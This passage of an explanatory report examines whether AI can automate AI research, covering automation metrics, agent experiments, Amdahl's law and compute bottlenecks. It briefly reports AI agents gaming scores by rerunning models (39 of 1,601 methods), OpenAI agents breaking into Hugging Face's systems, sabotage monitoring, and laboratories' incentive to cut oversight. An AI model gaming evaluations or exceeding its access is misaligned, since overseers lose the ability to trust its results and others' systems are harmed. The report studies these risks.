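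But the reply works better for describing the present than for predicting the future. The Census series measures adoption, and a firm can use AI for months before its output changes. The critics predict a large gain in capability that has not happened yet. If it happened inside a laboratory next month, the Census figure would not change until the laboratory released the model and more firms began to use it. Proponents of the normal-technology view and their critics would both expect a slow, steady rise at this stage, so the series cannot settle the dispute between them. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, but a survey of ordinary firms would give no warning of it.

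### Measuring automation where it happens

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that laboratories, governments and outside researchers could track instead. Some measure how much of the research is done by AI, and others measure how fast AI is progressing. A third group concerns the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Six of the 14 show most directly how far a laboratory has adopted its own models.

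| Metric | What would suggest more automation | What else could explain it, or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | More time spent directing agents and checking their work | The company changed its priorities |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps in performance between them | Funding and hiring conditions changed; firms may keep hiring for tasks that AI cannot do |
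| Computing power by use | Internal agents use more of it relative to customers | Models became cheaper to run; demand from customers changed |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | The share rises | Chips became more expensive, or training runs got larger |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations with little change | Staff understate its role to protect their reputations |
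| Lists of what agents may do | Agents may start training runs or change live code without approval | Staff grant exceptions, or approve requests without reading them |

The fourth metric divides spending on computing for R&D by all R&D spending, including salaries. If a laboratory spends $200 million on computing and $100 million on everything else, computing's share is 67%. Spending another $100 million on running research agents would raise the share to 75%, but so would spending it on a bigger training run. The breakdown of computing power by use would distinguish the two cases, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics.

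Two of the other eight metrics measure how well AI performs on research tasks, first on its own and then in comparison with people and with teams that combine people and AI. A third tracks algorithmic efficiency, and a fourth would use a survey to ask researchers how much AI helps them. The remaining four concern oversight. Laboratories would test whether models tend to misbehave, and would measure how often their monitoring catches a model that has been told to sabotage research in a controlled setting. They would also record real sabotage attempts, as well as defects in AI-generated work and how long each took to find.

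Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. They also note that research could be almost completely automated while one remaining human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. The metrics would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration. Once AI took over that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed. Someone who tracked only the level of automation could therefore raise a false alarm at first and later miss the acceleration.

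*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises a practical objection.

The paper, published in October 2026, notes that Chan and colleagues do not specify when automation becomes excessive, so a company or government that collected all 14 figures would still not know when to act. It adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed thresholds at which its own metrics would trigger limits. This objection matters more for regulation than for testing premise 1, because a measurement can help settle a factual dispute without a threshold.

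Laboratories have published parts of what the proposal calls for. According to Raj, Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see three things next: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how laboratories divide their R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would come much closer than lines of code to measuring AI's contribution to research.

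Outsiders would also need a way to check the numbers. Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest independent checks and confidential reporting to governments. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI supports legally requiring laboratories to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

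## Why machine learning research may be easier to automate than other sciences

Premise 2 is that AI can do enough of the research on AI. Machine learning, the study of how computers learn from data, is better suited to automation than most sciences because of five features of the work, though each has limits.

### Five features of the work

Most of the work in machine learning research is digital. Researchers read papers, write code, prepare data and study the output of training runs, so an agent that can handle text and run programs can take part in almost every step. In chemistry, an agent can read the papers, but someone still has to mix the chemicals.

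Machine learning experiments run on the same kind of machine as the AI agent. The agent can start a training run with a typed command, read the result as soon as the run ends and edit the code for the next one. With enough chips, it can run many experiments at once.

Software can score many machine learning results, for example by timing a training run or counting a model's correct answers. Naam doubts that self-improvement will run away, but he expects superhuman AI wherever software can generate endless practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world. His examples include chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. Machine learning fits this description less well than mathematics, because the same training run gives slightly different results each time and a lucky run can look like progress. Some results are also expensive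 to check. METR (2026) notes that developers may not know whether a change to pre-training helps a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

Failed experiments in machine learning are usually cheap and easy to undo. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, yet each had paid only about $3,000 to $4,000 for computing across all their winning entries. After a bad training run, a researcher can restore the previous version of the code in seconds. Research on agents can be an exception, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

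The people who build AI research agents do machine learning research themselves, so they can write realistic practice tasks and recognize a poor answer. Their companies also hold detailed records of past research, which Anthropic used to build a test of research decisions. Biologists make many of the equivalent decisions at the bench, where there is no transcript. However, the developers' familiarity with the work makes test results harder to interpret. For example, METR could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the NanoGPT speedrun, because neither company has said.

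### One experiment in each field

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train misbehaviour out of small language models. One target was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The table compares a machine-learning experiment from this study with a common experiment in cell biology, which tests whether switching off a gene slows the growth of cancer cells. The biology times are rough figures for a routine gene-editing experiment.

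| Step | Machine learning | Cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Read earlier results, choose a method and write the code: up to about an hour | Design and order the molecules that guide the cut in the DNA: 3 to 5 days |
| Make the change | Train the model: about 30 minutes | Edit the cells, then grow a population from a single edited cell: 3 to 5 weeks |
| Check the change | A second AI reads the code before training starts: minutes | Sequence the DNA and measure the protein: about a week |
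| Measure the effect | Run the benchmarks: minutes | Count the cells over several days, with repeats: about a week |
| Total | 1 to 2 hours | 6 to 8 weeks |

The total for machine learning is based on the pace of the study, in which five agents working on the same problem produced about 150 scored methods in at most 48 hours, or one per agent every 1.6 hours. At that pace, each agent could complete about 30 rounds in two days. Thirty rounds of the biology experiment, each designed after the last one ended, would take about four years.

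A biologist can run many experiments in parallel, but not when the design of one depends on the result of another. Robots could do the pipetting and work through the night, but human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, however capable the AI is.

The experiments in this example were fast even for machine learning. The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues warn that some misbehaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing a fix for such misbehaviour would take much longer.

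### What agents achieve when they have a score to improve

In an Anthropic test that Clark cites, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. The test is a small version of an experimental research loop, in which Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The code must still pass the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training would not become 52 times faster. Comparing models is more informative, because they all had the same task.

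Agents gain much less when people have already made the easy improvements. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. METR started agents from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

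The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes from the two best models and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. One favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which makes them less useful for other models. METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records and found no deep idea in the four that credited an AI agent alongside a person, but considers four records too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

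METR also used its experiment to estimate each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. On that basis, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. People had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest by then.

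These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement by humans cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR suggests that agents quickly find the kinds of improvement they are good at and then run out, so running the same agent twice would not double the gain.

Agents did better against people in two studies of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined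 work, with computing costs of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In a broader study, Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of misbehaviour and had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on each. The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions, and another benchmark stayed hidden from them. The top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases.

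Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The methods may also have made models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although drops of this size were within the test's margin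 of error. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance.

In a further test, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Human guidance may still be useful, because people had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks, and the researchers' ideas could only help with the method.

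### What agents achieve when the question is open

Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by sending the papers it writes to reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Developers can also submit many papers and publicize only the ones that succeed.

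Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

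The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The original authors found that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. Even so, they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

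The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several detectors without success, then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out weaknesses that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

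Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. The team, led partly by Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It published most of its reviews and logs so others could check its conclusions. The standard was also high, and a laboratory can benefit from many small improvements that NeurIPS would never accept. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

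*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents fell short because they needed a better idea, not because they lacked a score, since software could measure the gain.

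### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system doesn't have to choose its own tasks or reach a set success rate, and people can help it. Agents needed human help in over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

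Naam notes that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that the success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. METR, using its own coding tasks, put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at three hours. Naam also used Epoch AI's rule of thumb to convert GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score into an expected horizon of about four hours, 16 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

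Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. A benchmark task comes with full instructions, while a colleague may make a vague request or change their mind halfway through. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that benchmark results carry over to a laboratory, but it is a poorer guide to how useful the agents are, since an agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day.

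OpenAI's agents have improved since then. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers figures the company published in November 2026. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates still ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

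### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to choose good questions and approaches "research taste". Choosing a question requires judging what an answer would change, what others have already tried, and whether the available time and chips are enough to settle it. Once the work has started, researchers have to decide which results to trust and when to give up. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent looking for a detector discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then kept to its negative conclusion although it had about 110 hours left to look for a seventh.

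Anthropic has tried to measure research taste over short periods. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. That copy rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

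Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, more than two thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be detours for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions in most cases overall.

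Larger choices, such as which research programme to pursue, are harder to score. It may take a year to find out whether a programme was worthwhile, and the laboratory never learns what the rejected programme would have produced. A programme may also succeed because it received more chips rather than because it was the better idea.

Reviewers can give a verdict sooner, but they are unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI reviewers would be cheaper. They consistently rejected the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, but both were bad, so it is unclear whether these reviewers would have recognized a good one.

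AI judges have also scored originality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week trial in which 35 laboratories had 936 agents carry out studies, while people set the topics and budgets. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human ones without knowing who had written them. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, the agents scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and people scored 7.00. For novelty, people scored higher, with 7.45 to the agents' 7.05. That difference is meaningful only if the AI judges can assess novelty well.

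Rewarding novelty does not reliably produce better ideas. When Chen and colleagues required agents to propose methods that an AI judge considered original, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human proposals. In later safety tests, the more original method worked much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

Anthropic suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes. However, people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, so developers can collect many examples for models to learn from, while good examples of research choices accumulate slowly. Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research even if it never acquired taste. That depends on how much the remaining human work slows everything else down.

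OpenAI staff attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), another Russian news report. However, one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. A pre-training specialist also claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

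## What partial automation can achieve: Amdahl's law and Baumol effects

AI agents can do most of the engineering in a research project, but people still make most of the decisions about what to study and which results to trust. Premise 3 is that using AI for research speeds up progress despite these bottlenecks. Engineers and economists have long had ways to calculate how much a process can gain from partial automation, and the answers tend to be lower than people expect.

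### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI can do a fraction p of the work s times faster. That part now takes p/s of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 90% of the work in a one-year project 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, or about 40 days, which is about 9.2 times faster. The other 10% of the work takes as long as before, so it now makes up about 92% of the schedule.

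If AI did 90% of a project's work 100 times faster than humans, the whole project would go 9.2 times faster. Making AI faster at the same tasks would hardly help. At 1,000 times human speed, the project would go 9.9 times faster, and no increase in AI speed could raise this above 10. Giving AI half of the remaining human work, at 100 times human speed, would make the project 16.8 times faster.

The fraction p is a share of the time a project took before automation, so Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes cannot be used as p. If writing code took 30% of a project's time, writing all of it instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times faster. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the time lost by a researcher who can think about the next experiment while agents run the current one.

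### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied a similar pattern in costs. A string quartet takes as long to play a piece by Schubert as it did in the nineteenth century. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because other industries became more productive and could offer them better pay. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The Baumol effect is this tendency for costs to rise in activities whose productivity lags.

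A laboratory project might cost $100, of which $90 pays for work that AI can do and $10 for human judgement. If AI cuts the $90 to 90 cents, the project costs $10.90, and judgement accounts for 92% of it. This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, with dollars in place of days. But if every laboratory then competes for the few people who can supply that judgement and their pay triples, the project costs $30.90, so the total cost falls about threefold instead of ninefold.

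Computers went through something similar. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share fell because computing power got cheaper faster than businesses found uses for it.

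### How easily AI can replace what is scarce

Amdahl's law treats the human step as fixed, but a laboratory may be able to work around it. For example, it could have agents test all 50 ideas on a list instead of asking a researcher to pick the best one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easy such a swap is. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, and the laboratory responds by increasing its ratio of AI to human labour by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

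A standard formula connects the elasticity to output. Let A be the amount of AI labour, H the amount of human labour, Y the research output and σ the elasticity. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½A^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose A and H both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and only A grows. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/A + ½), which is Amdahl's law with p equal to one half. As A grows, ½/A shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2. If σ is 0.8, then r is −¼ and Y approaches (½)^(−4), which is 16. If σ is greater than 1, r is positive, so the AI term keeps growing and output has no ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(A × H), and output again has no ceiling.

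| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can therefore expect very different results. With 10 times the AI labour, the rows of the table differ by little more than a factor of two, so early gains from automation are a poor guide to the maximum gain.

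An elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, would put the ceiling in this example at about 1.35. They base it on estimates of how easily businesses have replaced workers with machines. Those estimates may not apply to researchers and AI agents, and computing power for experiments, rather than people, may be the scarce input in a laboratory.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

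*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), applies this reasoning to research. His model has three main quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. In his main examples, Jones represents the strength of the bottlenecks with an elasticity of 0.5.

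The laboratory in the model can divide its fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress, which raises the ceilings on how much automation can speed up research. If a laboratory spends half its budget on each and machines become unlimited, the money it saves on machines pays for twice as many researchers. Progress then speeds up fourfold, compared with twofold if the number of researchers is fixed. But the model does not account for changes in salaries, and the Baumol effect could raise them enough to cancel much of the extra speedup.

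Jones works through several cases for a field in which machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending.

| What changes | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| Only half of those machine tasks improve, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than before | 2.25 times |
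| Machines become infinitely productive and take over a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks humans now do, no matter how productive machines became at the tasks they already do. If AI took over 60% of the human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive. If it took over 80%, about 10 times would be enough.

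Some evidence supports the assumption about bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to the value used here. But they compared different combinations of people, and AI may not combine with people in the same way. Benjamin Jones also points out that his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

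But matrix inversion is a narrow task, and language models can already help with many parts of a project. Benjamin Jones expects much larger gains in fields where thinking is nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly like software design, but it also depends on experiments. His multiples are for the first effect of an advance in AI, and later gains would be smaller if new ideas became harder to find.

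### Running research in parallel

Removing people from the work would not by itself let a laboratory use any number of agents productively. A factory can double its output by doubling its workers, because a second identical car is worth as much as the first, but making the same discovery twice adds no value. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) therefore argues that automated research depends on how well a laboratory can divide the work.

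He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many join the project, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it, test it and repeat the process. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily shorten each run. Agents must also avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

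Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools and methods for coordinating research done in parallel. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can coordinate. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, this limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology does, progress can still explode, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

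Trammell does not know which case applies, but he gives reasons for optimism about agents. They can share code and experiment logs immediately, and a new copy needs no training. Developers might eventually make agents think in more varied ways than the members of a human team. At present, agents think much more alike than people do, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr.

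Early experiments indicate that better organization helps. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes agents that tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. In seven comparisons, agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles produced kernels that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared findings without specialized roles. Because the second range has a larger maximum, sharing alone must have produced slower kernels than working independently in at least one comparison. Agents that read one another's results may all settle on the same idea too early.

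Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a broader argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects more losses and repetition as laboratories add agents and computing power. Progress would then look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. He names three sources of friction:

- Agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things.
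- Agents built on similar models tend to find similar solutions, and people struggle to direct many of them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Few people can make good use of 30 to 40, and fewer still could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day.
- People will keep deciding which projects get expensive computing power. Lambert considers this a minor drag on progress, but one that better models will not remove.

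OpenAI's ratio of about three agent-workdays to each human workday is a weak test of the second point, because Lambert expects large gains at that ratio. Agents that assign work to other agents could also reduce the need for human direction, but this would not make the agents' ideas more varied.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an account of 12 weeks of automated research on two commercial systems, fits Lambert's description. More than 150 rounds of changes by an agent showed that one system could not improve on two goals at once. A person then got around the problem by designing a separate processing step. The paper claims that the agent "could never have proposed" this step, but one case is not enough to support that. The agent's search was still useful because it showed the person where the limit was.

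Lambert concedes that engineering is becoming automated and that basic model research will follow. He also thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers. But he doubts that this would produce new approaches to AI, so he doubts it would lead to a rapid takeoff. He offers no measurement of how quickly the losses grow, so his expectation of near-linear progress is a judgement.

### Why the ceilings can rise

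These ceilings apply only while the division of work between people and machines stays fixed. If people do 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year, the ceiling rises to 20 after one year and 40 after two. Research could therefore keep getting faster even while people remain the bottleneck.

Past automation worked similarly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth from then to 2023. Improving the machines that did already automated tasks would have contributed little. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

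New tools can also create work for people. Benjamin Jones notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people continued to do a large share of the important work. In AI laboratories, agents have produced so much code that checking it has become a large job. If new human tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, the limit on the overall speedup stays the same.

A laboratory can also reorganize its work around whatever is scarce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to concentrate it on the bottleneck. AI could also help people with the tasks they keep. In the first example, if agents prepared the evidence so well that researchers made their decisions in half the time, the speed-up would rise from 9.2 to 16.9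 without AI taking over any more tasks. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Reorganization may move the bottleneck rather than remove it. If agents test 50 ideas because a researcher has no time to choose among them, the laboratory needs less human judgement but up to 50 times as much computing power.

Bottlenecks may limit the speedup from partial automation but still leave one large enough to matter. If algorithmic efficiency normally improves fourfold in a year, doubling the pace would make it improve sixteenfold. Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about the wider economy. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's. AI progress could therefore get faster despite severe bottlenecks, which is the weak conclusion, but the strong conclusion requires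 a larger acceleration.

Bottlenecks may also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. Charles Jones points out that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system even if the rest of the economy still depended on slow human work. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise concede that slow diffusion does not protect society from misuse.

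### If the last human task disappears

As AI gets faster, the remaining human work limits the total speed-up more. If AI does 99% of the work a million times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 100, compared with a million if AI does all of the work at that speed. Laboratories would therefore have a growing incentive to remove the last 1% of human work, and they could do so before AI could do it as well as people. If that work were checking what the agents had done, for example, a laboratory could remove it by accepting less oversight.

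Jones and Tonetti compare three possible long-run cases for the whole economy. If 5% of tasks are never automated, unlimited automation of the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold at their chosen elasticity. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If AI takes over every task within a finite time, growth becomes explosive. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth could either slow or become explosive. Coey objects that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself.

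Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion either. The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates making AI smarter from making it run on less compute. It finds that if models only became smarter, a laboratory could run no more automated researchers on its chips than before, and exponential growth could not continue. Efficiency gains have the same effect as population growth, because they let the laboratory run more researchers on the same chips.

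People disagree about whether the last human task will disappear. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Benjamin Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. However, future AI systems might be able to learn the new work they create, which earlier machines could not do.

Research taste, which Lambert expects to be one of the final bottlenecks, may already be improving quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts and expresses each model's taste as a multiple of computing power. Since GPT-5.2, this multiple has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas the AI Futures Project's model assumed a doubling about every 8 points. Using the faster rate raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating from 51%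 to 88%. The simulations start after AI has fully automated coding, and *TasteVal* describes the results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

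## Whether compute for experiments limits automated research

An AI system with excellent research taste would waste fewer experiments but would still have to run some. Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself most often cite compute for experiments as the bottleneck that would remain once AI could do the researchers' thinking.

### Queueing for the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 chips for a day. The laboratory can run 100 experiments a day, one for each researcher. If it adds 9,900 AI researchers, it can still run only 100 experiments a day, so each researcher gets a turn every 100 days. Progress speeds up only if the AI researchers make experiments use less compute or provide more information.

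Tom Davidson extends this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he ultimately doubts it. A laboratory might use its extra researchers to get the most out of every experiment and advance quickly for a while. But as the easy ideas ran out, each further gain would take more experiments, so progress would slow again if the number of chips were fixed.

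Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models. It put total spending on R&D compute at $5 billion, based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI made its own estimate of the cost of the final runs, about $500 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that the 90% includes both experiments and synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) of R&D compute spending. Chips sit idle more often during experimental work, so it may account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

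Heavy spending shows that laboratories value experiments, but not how much faster they would advance with many more researchers and the same chips. That depends on how easily research labour can replace compute.

### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how compute limits research as an elasticity of substitution. A value below 1 means that a fixed supply of chips caps the speed of research.

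Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. They measured how much the companies increased research compute per employee in response.

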